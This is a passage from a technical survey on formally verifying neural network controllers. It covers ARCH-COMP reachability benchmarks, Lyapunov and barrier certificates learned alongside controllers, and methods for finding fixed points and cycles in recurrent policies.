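The programs in ARCH-COMP combine these tools differently. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, uses Taylor models for the plant and CROWN's linear bounds for the network. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but uses zonotopes for the network. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which allow products of the unknowns, so they can describe curved sets.

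Splitting the starting set makes any of these methods more precise, because each approximation then covers a smaller range, but a poor underlying method can require many pieces. An earlier specification required the two-neuron loop to come within 0.1 of zero in five steps from any start in [−2, 2]. The proof takes about 2,500 equal pieces with plain intervals but only one with linear bounds, which show that every state lies between −1.4 and 1.4 after one step. From there, the distance from zero halves exactly at each step. If a plant had four state variables and the range of each had to be split into 2,500 pieces, the proof would take 39 trillion pieces.

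### What the programs can prove about loops

ARCH-COMP 2026 had 12 benchmarks and four participating programs. All the controllers were small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives the computing time for some of the proofs. The fourth program, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are not directly comparable with the others'.

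| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor climb | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| CartPole | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No proof | No proof | No proof |

In the cruise control task, one car is 79 to 100 metres behind another when the front car starts to brake. All the programs proved that the rear car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. This is one of the easier tasks because the controller has 100 neurons and the cars move only forwards.

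The quadrotor has 12 state variables. It starts up to 0.4 metres from a reference point in each direction, with some initial velocity, and has to climb to a height of about one metre. CORA proved this without splitting the starting set, while CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 pieces and took about a hundred times as long. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers cut the starting range of each of the six varying quantities to a hundredth of its original size. Its proof therefore covers only a trillionth of the original set's volume, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct.

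CartPole requires a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. CORA's developers had to shrink each starting range to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume of starting states. The controller updates every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues think these frequent updates make the bounds too loose for most of the programs.

In the docking task, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The plant is simple and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays below the limit for half the required range of starting velocities, but no program proved this for the full range. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, whose safe region has a curved boundary.

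The controllers in the airplane benchmark and one version of the double pendulum benchmark violate their safety specifications, and the programs showed this within seconds. JuliaReach found a violation in each by running a simulation from the highest permitted starting value of every variable. It is sensible to run such a simulation before attempting any proof.

The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the programs solved almost the same ones. JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks but still solved none of the open ones. Progress on closed loops therefore looks much slower than on networks alone, though one year with four programs is limited evidence.

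### Training that makes proofs easier

A developer can train a controller in a way meant to make it easier to verify. One ARCH-COMP task compares two controllers for a small robot that has six seconds to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. Both controllers have the same design, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One learned from individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the training program represented uncertainty about each state as a set of states and adjusted the weights according to the network's output for the whole set.

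CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the controller trained on sets and 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach also verified both, but it divided the starting set into 25 pieces for the first and 640 for the second. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the controller trained on sets. That controller was easier to verify with all four programs, which use different methods, so the advantage probably comes from the controller and not from a particular verifier.

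A likely reason is that training on sets discourages the network from reacting sharply to small changes in its input. Sharp reactions spread neighbouring states apart, so the verifier has to track a larger set. They are also undesirable in a real controller because its sensors are never exact.

Such training can make a network perform worse. Two of the image classifiers in Kaulen's benchmark have the same design and were trained on the same images. The one trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255 of the range classified 83.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, while the one trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 classified 57.2 percent correctly. A controller could also perform worse if training made it too slow to react to changes that matter.

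### Comparison with networks in use

The verified quadrotor controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same size as the network that won races for the Delft team, so network size alone no longer prevents a proof. But the verified controller updates ten times a second, so a proof over five seconds covers 50 steps. The Delft network would take 2,500 steps in the same period. It also flies its drone at the limits of the motors, where the drone's motion is harder to model than in a gentle climb.

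The difference is far greater for networks that use camera images. The quadrotor controller has fewer than 10,000 parameters. The driving network that KE:SAI released has 68 million, and OpenVLA, a widely used open robot model, has about 7 billion. These networks also take thousands of pixel values as input instead of a dozen measurements.

VNN-COMP includes networks as large as KE:SAI's, but only for single decisions about nearly identical images. A closed-loop proof would need useful bounds over all the images a car might see from its possible positions, and then over the images that follow each possible command. Faster computers alone are unlikely to make this practical, because the verifier also needs equations that produce the images.

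### What a proof covers, and for how long

Within its limits, a successful proof is stronger than any number of tests. The quadrotor's starting set has six varying quantities. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take a million simulated flights and still leave gaps between the tested points. CORA's proof covers every point in the set and took 33 seconds. Unlike the statistical guarantees from testing, it also requires no assumption about how often each starting state occurs.

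The proof covers only the steps up to the time limit, and a system can be safe until then and fail soon afterwards. Suppose a specification requires the two-neuron loop to stay between −6 and 6 for ten steps, from any start between −5.1 and 5.1. The loop meets this specification, and a verifier could prove it. But a vehicle that starts at 5.1 is at about 5.62 after ten steps and still moving away from the lane, and it passes 6 at the thirteenth step.

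Longer time limits help only while the bounds stay tight. Alternatively, one can prove that the system ends each period in a state where the proof applies again. Every starting state in [−2, 2] leads to a state in [−1.4, 1.4] after one step. The second interval lies inside the first, so the same one-step proof applies to every later step, and the vehicle never leaves [−2, 2].

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used this idea for a simulated model racing car that steers using a laser scanner. They built tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, ordinary left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns. They trained separate small controllers for ordinary and sharp turns, and other networks to recognise the kind of segment from the laser readings. A single larger controller, trained on one whole track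 for comparison, never completed a lap.

For each of the five kinds of segment, they proved that a car entering through a specified region reaches the end without hitting a wall, and leaves in a state from which it can safely enter any of the five kinds. The guarantee therefore covers tracks of any length made from these segments. It holds even when the car temporarily misidentifies a segment, because the proof includes the recognition networks and their mistakes.

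The calculated entry region is only 8 centimetres wide, and the car has to travel at exactly 2.4 metres per second and point along the track to within about a quarter of a degree. Ivanov and colleagues still had to divide the starting set for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60 hours. The calculations for the networks took only about 5 percent of this time. Much of the rest was spent on laser rays that could hit either of two walls, because the verifier had to follow each possibility separately. The four turns together took about 36,500 hours of computing, which would be more than four years if the pieces had run one after another.

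## Proofs without a time limit using Lyapunov and barrier functions

The one-step proof for the interval from −2 to 2 covers unlimited time because every step that starts in the interval also ends in it. With several state variables, a set that traps trajectories usually has a curved boundary whose shape is hard to guess. Engineers therefore look for a *certificate*, a function of the state whose values define such a set.

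### The Lyapunov conditions

Written out for a loop x(t+1) = g(x(t)) and some region around its target x*, the conditions on a Lyapunov function V are:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other state x

For a plant in continuous time, the last condition is that V has a negative rate of change along the motion.

Only the last condition involves the loop, and it concerns a single step. To extend it to unlimited time, engineers choose ρ small enough that the *sublevel set*, which contains all states with V(x) < ρ, lies inside the region. If a trajectory starts in this set, V is lower after one step, so the next state is also in the set and the condition applies again. V keeps falling but can't go below zero. If V and g are continuous and the set is bounded, V can level off only at a state where it no longer falls, which is the target.

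Many programs require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step. After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the proof also guarantees a minimum speed of convergence.

For the two-neuron loop, V = x² works because the vehicle gets closer to the centre at every step whenever it is less than 5 units away. At x = 5 and x = −5, V stays at 25, and farther out it rises. The sublevel set V < 25 is therefore the same region of attraction found from the fixed points. If V has to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, the proof covers a slightly smaller region. From 4.9 the vehicle moves only to 4.88 and V falls by 0.8 percent, so a proof with κ = 0.008 covers every start within 4.9 units of the centre.

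### Barrier functions

If a vehicle only has to avoid unsafe states, a barrier function h is enough. It must be zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and h(g(x)) ≥ 0 must hold whenever h(x) ≥ 0. Then no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe state, after any number of steps. For continuous time, Li and colleagues require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some positive α. This means h can't decrease at the edge of the safe set, where it is zero. Inside the set h may decrease, but the maximum rate shrinks in proportion to h.

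In the two-neuron loop, the barrier h = 16 − x² proves that a vehicle starting within 4 units of the centre stays within 4, since from 4 it moves to 3.8. The function 25 − x² is also a valid barrier, but its safe set contains the fixed points at 5 and −5, from which a vehicle would never return to its lane.

A Lyapunov function doesn't guarantee safety by itself. As Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a system can move far away from its target before coming back. To prove both safety and convergence, engineers need a sublevel set of the function that contains no unsafe state.

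Certificates can also allow for disturbances. Suppose gusts push the vehicle by up to 0.5 in either direction at every step. The vehicle still cannot leave the interval from −r to r if 1.2r − 1 + 0.5 ≤ r, which holds for r up to 2.5. Below r = 1.43, where the command is not saturated, the condition is instead 0.5r + 0.5 ≤ r, so r must be at least 1. These gusts, half as strong as the largest command, therefore halve the region that engineers can certify.

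### What a Lyapunov function rules out

V can't fall at a second fixed point, because the state there doesn't change. It also can't fall at every step of a cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the cycle closes. So if a region contains another fixed point or a cycle, no Lyapunov function for the target exists there, however large the network that represents V. Finding a valid Lyapunov function therefore proves that the region contains no other fixed points or cycles, without a search for them.

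Without such obstacles, V can still be hard to find. Control theorists have proved that well-behaved systems have a Lyapunov function wherever trajectories converge, but it need not have a convenient form. An example from Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo has two state variables, with rates of change

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Every trajectory converges to zero, because x₂ decays to zero and x₁ then does too. Yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. This is one reason to represent V by a neural network, which can take many more shapes than a polynomial.

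### Learning a controller and its certificate together

Chang and colleagues trained the controller and V together. Their program draws sample states and adjusts both sets of weights to reduce a penalty, which is positive wherever V is negative or fails to fall. A second program then searches the whole region for a *counterexample*, a state that violates a condition. The first program adds any counterexamples to its training data and trains again. The cycle ends when the search proves that none remain.

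Chang and colleagues searched for violations with a solver called dReal, which never misses one but sometimes reports a state that only nearly violates a condition. These false alarms are harmless because they become extra training data. For an inverted pendulum, which a motor must balance upright, training and search took about 26 seconds. The conditions held within a distance of 6 from the target, measured over the angle and angular speed together.

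Chang and colleagues note, however, that their learned controller was "almost always linear in practice". They started from a standard linear controller because training from random weights rarely produced a good one, so their work mainly shows that a neural network can serve as the certificate.

Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, used ReLU networks for both the controller and V, and made the search much faster. Their program runs many rounds of a quick stepwise search, of the kind many verifiers run before a proof, and only then turns to an exact solver. On the pendulum, the whole procedure took 8 seconds on average, compared with more than 300 seconds when the exact solver did all the searching. It certified a region of attraction with an area of 61, compared with 11 for the method of Chang and colleagues.

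V hardly falls near the target, so rounding errors can hide whether it falls. Wu and colleagues therefore leave out a small neighbourhood extending 0.1 in each direction from the target. They prove that every trajectory from the certified region reaches this neighbourhood and then stays close to it, which is enough for most machines.

### From a pendulum to a drone with a laser scanner

These programs required V to fall throughout a box and then searched for the largest sublevel set inside it. For the two-neuron loop, a box from −6 to 6 would fail this test, although the controller works from every starting point up to 5. An engineer could shrink the box here, but with six state variables, a box that fits inside the region of attraction may be very small.

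Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed the condition so that V has to fall only inside the sublevel set. For every state x in the box, at least one of these must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box

With ρ = 24 and κ = 0.008, the two-neuron loop passes this test on the box from −6 to 6. The states beyond 4.9 satisfy the first line, so it doesn't matter that V rises at some of them.

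This change made it possible to verify a controller that has to make a drone hover. The drone is modeled as a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The search found counterexamples throughout training under the old condition, but under the new one α,β-CROWN proved the result in 1.1 hours. Yang and colleagues used only the search during training, because it takes little compute, and ran the full proof afterwards.

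They also certified a drone that can't observe its own state and has to fly at a constant height using six distance readings from a laser scanner. A second network, the *observer*, keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it with each reading. The proof must cover every combination of true state and estimation error within the certified region, a total of eight variables, and took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues describe this as the first formal certificate for a quadrotor that works from sensor readings alone.

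The same paper corrects an earlier result by Wu and colleagues, who had reported a certificate for a six-variable aircraft model after an average of 13 hours of computing. Yang and colleagues found that the checking program had skipped parts of the region, and that the corrected version failed. The largest system that Wu and colleagues certified is therefore a cart with a pole, which has four variables.

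A network that passes the quick search for counterexamples can still be slow to verify, because the verifier's bounds may be loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses those bounds during training. The program divides the region into boxes, calculates a bound on the worst violation in each, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Where the bound stays too loose, the program splits the box. Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

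### Going through every linear piece

Yarbrough and colleagues' program Hyperlyve represents V as a ReLU network and checks the network's linear regions one at a time.

To find the regions, Hyperlyve starts in one, works out which flat walls enclose it, and steps through each wall into the neighbouring region by switching the neurons that change there. It repeats this until it finds no new region. It begins with the regions of the network's first layer. The second layer divides each of these into smaller ones independently, so many processors can work at once without exchanging results.

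In each final region, Hyperlyve evaluates V at the corners and then bounds V's rate of change. Because the slope of V is constant there, Hyperlyve only needs to approximate the plant's equations and the controller. α,β-CROWN normally has to approximate V as well, which makes its bounds looser.

Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure comes from a single comparison on an ACAS Xu network, where Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and the competing tool Relucent took 1,212. Another tool took 350 seconds on the same network, and one of the competing tools was faster than Hyperlyve on three small networks. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on large networks. It listed the aerospace controller's 6.4 million regions in 16 minutes, while neither competing tool finished within an hour.

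The region-by-region check also helps training by finding many counterexamples. On an early, faulty V, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each stopped at the first counterexample, after about two seconds. Hyperlyve found its first in about the same time and had found 221 across the region after 12 seconds.

Only two of the systems in these experiments have neural controllers. One is a pendulum, and the other is a robot arm with two joints and four state variables, whose controller has four layers of 64 neurons. Training and verifying V took 11 seconds for the pendulum and 53 minutes for the arm. Hyperlyve checked the arm's finished V in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck timed out after an hour. Hyperlyve also handled an epidemic model with ten state variables, which has no controller, in 77 seconds.

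Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, which claims too much because trajectories can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere in it. One of their test systems is the example of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, on a box from −10 to 10 in both variables. On the trajectory that starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, x₁ grows to about 810 before it shrinks. This trajectory returns to the box, but a check that covers only the box can't prove that. Without a further argument, the proof guarantees convergence only for trajectories that start in the largest sublevel set of V inside the box.

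### The shape of the certificate

A long, thin sublevel set touches the side of the verified box early and leaves most of the box uncertified. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, limit how thin it can get. They define

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network built so that it never changes the distance between two points by less than a factor μ or more than a factor ν. V is therefore zero at the target and lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance everywhere else. The program only has to prove that V falls, and the ratio of ν to μ limits how stretched the sublevel sets can be.

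On the pendulum, this design certified an average area of 132, compared with 40 for an ordinary network and 60 for a simple quadratic function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then extended the verified box outwards, one ring at a time, until a proof failed. This increased the average area to 821 without retraining. A network is not always the better certificate, though. For a car following a circular path, the quadratic function certified the largest area after the extension, 56 compared with 24.

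The size of these regions depends heavily on the motor's strength. In this version of the pendulum, which Wu and colleagues also used, the motor is about eight times as strong as gravity's greatest pull, so it can hold the pendulum at any angle. Yang and colleagues also certified a pendulum whose motor is only a third as strong as gravity's greatest pull. That motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright, so the limit on commands matters much more.

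| Work | System | State variables | What the proof covers | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Conditions hold up to distance 6 | 26 s |
| Wu and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Average area 61 | 8 s |
| Wu and colleagues | Cart with pole | 4 | Average size 0.021, in a box of volume 16 | Up to 1.6 h |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Region shown only in two-dimensional slices | 1.1 h, proof only |
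| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with laser scanner | 8, with estimation errors | Region shown only in two-dimensional slices | 8.9 h, proof only |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm | 4 | Conditions hold up to 0.39 in each variable | 53 min |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Average area 132, then 821 | 4.3 min |

### Chains of certificates and proofs by hand

A long task may need a V too complicated to learn in one piece. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, divide the task among several certificates, so that each V has to describe only one stage. They applied this to a spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning. The first certificate proves that the spacecraft moves from an outer region into a smaller one without entering an unsafe state. Each later certificate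 must cover the region that the previous one leads into, and the last proves that the spacecraft reaches its goal.

In the two-neuron loop, one certificate could prove that the vehicle gets from 4.9 to within 1.43 of the centre, where the command no longer saturates. Another could prove that it gets from there to the centre.

People have already proved many control strategies safe by hand, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses such proofs. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that gives the safe commands in each state, and a proof that any controller that follows the rule stays safe forever. A verifier then only has to show that the network always outputs a command inside the envelope.

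For the two-neuron loop, a suitable envelope for states between −4 and 4 is

−4 ≤ 1.2x − u ≤ 4.

A vehicle at position x, measured from the centre, moves to 1.2x − u when the controller gives command u. If the controller keeps 1.2x − u between −4 and 4 for every x in that range, a vehicle that starts within 4 units of the centre stays within 4 units. At x = 4, for example, the command must be at least 0.8, and the network gives 1. After retraining the network, engineers would have to recheck only this condition, because the argument about the vehicle stays the same.

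Teuber and colleagues proved that an airborne collision-avoidance system stays safe indefinitely in some scenarios, and they found the unsafe cases in others. The similar VerticalCAS task in ARCH-COMP covers only ten seconds. VerSAILLE requires an existing safety argument. Finding one is realistic for braking distances and aircraft separation, but much less so for driving through a crowded market.

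### Is it still necessary to understand the network?

α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the plant and V as one large function and calculates bounds on it. It uses the weights, but nobody has to know what any neuron does. One could conclude that there is no need to understand a network's internal workings, since a certificate already settles where every trajectory in its region ends up. For the planar quadrotor this seems right. An account of its neurons would add little to the proof that it returns to hovering, at least for an engineer who only wants to know whether it does.

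The certified systems are small, however. Yang and colleagues name the number of state variables as a remaining obstacle, and the control tasks in VNN-COMP's certificate benchmarks have only two to six state variables. Researchers also trained most of the controllers together with their certificates, so these results provide little evidence about networks trained only for performance.

Memory makes this worse, because a certificate for a recurrent controller must cover its hidden state too. If a drone has six state variables and its controller has 64 hidden values, the certificate must cover 70 variables. Splitting each variable's range in half would give about 10²¹ boxes.

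The drone with the laser scanner has a memory, since its observer carries an estimate from one step to the next. Its designers made each number in that memory an estimate of a particular state variable, so they could define an estimation error and train the observer to keep it small. The drone's certificate depends on these assigned meanings, which the numbers in an ordinary recurrent network's memory don't have.

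All these proofs also need equations for the plant. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) train one network to model an unknown plant, then learn a controller and a certificate for it. This removes the need to write the equations by hand, but a guarantee for the real machine still requires a bound on the learned model's error. Understanding the controller would not help much here, because the missing knowledge is about the plant.

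It could help when the search for a certificate fails. Suppose a loop has two state variables and follows

a(t+1) = 1.5b(t) and b(t+1) = 0.5a(t).

Every two steps multiply both variables by 0.75, so the loop converges. If a program proposes V = a² + b², the search finds a counterexample at a = 0, b = 1, where V rises from 1 to 2.25. The proposed certificate is at fault, because V = a² + 3b² works. If 0.5 is replaced by 0.7, every two steps multiply both variables by 1.05, so the loop diverges and no certificate exists. The search still finds the same counterexample, with the same rise in V.

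Two simulation steps are enough to tell these loops apart, but a trained controller may converge from nearly every start that engineers try and still have an unwanted cycle somewhere in the region. More training of V can't succeed on a region that contains such a cycle, so an engineer who finds one knows that either the controller or the region has to change.

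## Fixed points and cycles observed inside recurrent controllers

An engineer can also look for unwanted cycles directly, before anyone proposes a certificate. In a recurrent controller, the search usually starts with the hidden state. Many of the methods come from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits and then study how the networks do their tasks.

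### A memory made of one neuron

A single neuron can store one bit if it feeds its output back to itself:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and b is the input from the sensors. With no input, the fixed points satisfy h = tanh(2h), which has three solutions: 0, about 0.96 and about −0.96. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the right-hand side, 2(1 − h²). The slope is 2 at 0, so deviations double there, and about 0.17 at the other two points, so deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size.

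Suppose a car's controller uses this neuron to remember a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van. A value near −0.96 means that someone is there, and a value near 0.96 means that nobody is. A constant positive input moves the lower stable state and the unstable state towards each other. They meet where the slope is exactly 1, at h = −0.71, and this happens when

b = artanh(h) − 2h = −0.88 + 1.41 = 0.53.

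For any larger input, neither state exists and every trajectory goes to the upper one.

| Constant input b | Stable states | Unstable state | What happens to a stored −0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.96 and 0.96 | 0 | It stays |
| 0.5 | −0.80 and 0.99 | −0.59 | It survives an input of any length |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | None | It flips after 12 steps |
| 1 | 0.99 | None | It flips after 3 steps |

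If glare in the camera raises the input, but never above 0.5 in any test, the controller keeps its memory of the pedestrian in every test, however long the glare lasts. At 0.6, it loses that memory after 12 steps. The threshold of 0.53 follows from the equation, so an engineer can predict this failure without testing stronger glare. A short test at 0.6 would miss the failure because the state rises by as little as 0.03 per step. If the glare ends after 11 steps, the neuron returns to −0.96.

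### Finding fixed points in larger networks

With hundreds of neurons, nobody can solve these equations by hand. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turn the problem into a minimisation. For a network that updates its memory by h(t+1) = φ(h(t), y(t)), the engineer holds the sensor reading y constant and defines

q(h) = ½|φ(h, y) − h|²,

which is half the squared distance that the hidden state moves in one step. It is zero at the fixed points and nowhere else. A program starts from many hidden states that occurred while the network was doing its task, and adjusts each one to reduce q. (Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, with speed in place of the distance per step, and note that the method carries over.)

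Running the network would find the attracting fixed points but miss *saddles*, which attract trajectories in some directions and repel them in others. Saddles matter because trajectories that pass on different sides of one can end at different attractors. The search may also stop where q is small but not zero. The state changes slowly near such a *slow point*, as the single neuron's does near −0.74 when the input is 0.6.

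The next step is to *linearise* the network near the fixed point, replacing it with a matrix J of its slopes there. A small deviation d then follows d(t+1) ≈ Jd(t). The *eigenvalues* of J are the factors by which it multiplies deviations in particular directions. If all of them have a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is attracting. If one has a magnitude above 1, deviations in that direction grow. With a pair of complex eigenvalues, the deviation also rotates, at a frequency the pair determines.

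Eigenvalues also distinguish the two loops that gave the same counterexample in the search for a Lyapunov function. The converging loop has eigenvalues of 0.87 and −0.87, and the diverging loop has eigenvalues of 1.02 and −1.02.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to store three bits, which short pulses on three inputs could switch. They searched from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attracting, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. They then varied the strength of one pulse. With stronger pulses, the trajectory came closer to a saddle, until the network switched to the other memory. The saddle therefore determines how strong a pulse must be to switch memories, as the unstable state does for the single neuron.

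Another network, with 200 neurons, produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. For each of 51 inputs, the search found an unstable fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the point's eigenvalues closely predicted the oscillation's frequency. These points exist only when the input is present, so an engineer who sets the input to zero will not find them.

A 100-neuron network had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. It stored the two values as a position on a surface of slow points. This position barely changed during a normal run of about 30 seconds but drifted over 1,000 seconds. A controller with this kind of memory could pass every test of ordinary length and still lose its estimate during a long wait.

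### Listing fixed points and cycles exactly

This kind of search can miss fixed points because its results depend on where it starts. For ReLU networks, an exact method is to solve the fixed-point equation for each linear piece and check that the solution lies in that piece. This method gave the fixed points of the two-neuron loop. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) extends it to cycles in recurrent ReLU networks.

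A made-up network with one neuron is enough to show how this works:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) − 2ReLU(z(t)) + 1.

If the neuron is off, a fixed point must satisfy z = 0.5z + 1, which gives z = 2. But the neuron is on at 2, so this is not a fixed point. If the neuron is on, the equation is z = −1.5z + 1, which gives z = 0.4. The neuron is on at 0.4, so this is a fixed point, but the slope of −1.5 makes it unstable. There is also a two-step cycle in which the neuron is on at z = 0.86 and off at z = −0.29. The product of the two slopes is −0.75, so the cycle is attracting. A controller with this memory would keep oscillating even if its input were constant.

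In a network with M such neurons, a cycle of k steps has about 2^(Mk) possible on-off patterns. For 20 neurons and ten steps, that is about 10^60. SCYFI, a program by Eisenmann and colleagues, avoids trying them all. It picks a pattern and solves the equations, and if the solution doesn't fit that pattern, it next tries the pattern that the solution does fit. In the example, starting with the neuron off gives 2, where the neuron is on, so the program tries "on" next and succeeds. In tests on networks with two neurons, the number of patterns tried grew only linearly with the length of the cycle. With unlimited restarts, SCYFI would almost surely find every fixed point and cycle, but a finite run doesn't guarantee a complete list.

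For some networks, it is possible to list every fixed point. In a *low-rank* network, the neurons influence each other only through a few combined signals. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that with N neurons and R signals, the number of equations to solve grows only as N^R. With 100 neurons and two signals, each neuron's threshold is a line in a plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. Each region corresponds to one pattern of neurons above and below threshold, and without the low-rank structure there could be 2^100 such patterns.

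A list of a network's fixed points and cycles holds for only one set of weights. Eisenmann and colleagues followed a network as it learned to reproduce the voltage of a nerve cell. Shortly before one jump in the training error, the network's output resembled the recorded voltage. At the jump, an attractor vanished to infinity and the network's state diverged. Retraining a controller could also make an attractor vanish, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for every version.

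Saddles can also be used to calculate the boundary between two regions of attraction, which consists of the states that converge to a saddle instead of to either attractor. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) starts at a saddle and assembles the boundary piece by piece by following the saddle's attracting directions backwards in time. In a network with 15 state variables that had learned to choose between two options, the attractors for the two choices lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary. In a network trained on a nerve cell, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the spiking cycle at least 2.3, so a smaller disturbance could push the network out of rest than out of spiking.

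An engineer would want the same number for a controller, because it is the smallest disturbance to its memory that can permanently change its behaviour. But the method finds a boundary only if it has the right saddle, and it requires a network whose steps can be reversed. The researchers added a penalty in training to encourage this reversibility. The method also fails to describe the boundary where chaos folds it endlessly.

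### The network alone and the network in its loop

So far, the input to the network has been constant or absent, but in a closed loop it changes as the vehicle moves. The network's attractors under a frozen input describe what the memory would do if the sensor readings stopped changing. The attractors of the network and its environment together, in the pair (x, h), describe what the vehicle will do, and they can differ completely from those under a frozen input.

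Suppose the two-neuron controller steers by a running average h of the distance from the lane centre, not by the latest distance x:

h(t+1) = (1 − a)h(t) + ax(t),

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − clip(0.7h(t), −1, 1).

If x is frozen, h converges to x for any weight a between 0 and 1, so the network has a single attracting fixed point for every input. In the closed loop, the eigenvalues at the centre of the lane have magnitude √(1.2 − 0.5a) when a is 0.5 or 0.3. With a = 0.5 the magnitude is 0.97, and the vehicle returns slowly to the centre. With a = 0.3 it is 1.02, and each swing goes farther than the last because the average reacts too late. The limit on the command eventually stops the swings from growing, and the vehicle then weaves about 3.2 units to either side, completing a full swing about every 20 steps.

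Analyzing the network with its inputs held constant could not reveal the weaving. Testing for the stability property that Bonassi and colleagues describe could not reveal it either. A network with this property forgets its starting state and settles to one equilibrium for each constant input. A feedforward controller, such as the Delft racing network, has no hidden state, so only its closed loop can have attractors.

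### Agents in mazes and video games

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, analysed trained agents together with their environments. Some agents had to find a goal in a 10-by-10 maze while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of cells around them. Others played games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels that includes CoinRun. Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row. After each round, the agent returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the maze or level.

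After a few rounds, the agents repeated the same route and their hidden states followed closed loops. In the cycles that the researchers checked, the hidden state returned to within about 0.00001 of its earlier value. The loops appeared in simple recurrent networks, in GRUs (whose gates control what the memory keeps) and in Mamba, a newer design. They also appeared with two very different training methods, PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and evolution strategies (which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well).

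To test whether the loops attract, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in one run, and measured the separation δ between the runs over K = 1,000 steps. They averaged the logarithm of its growth per step, which comes to roughly

λ = (1/K) ln(δ(K)/δ(0)).

For the trained networks λ was nearly always negative, so the disturbance shrank. For networks with random weights it was positive.

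The intermediate separations cancel in this average, so λ depends only on the first and last separations. A deviation that grows large before it decays, as in the example of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, would still give a negative λ over a long run, even if it took a car off the road before decaying.

Li and colleagues also plotted how agents recovered from larger disturbances. Agents in mazes and most games returned to their loops quickly. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or fish move independently of the player, some agents wandered for much longer before they approached a stable pattern. Traffic is more like these games than like a maze, because other vehicles also move independently.

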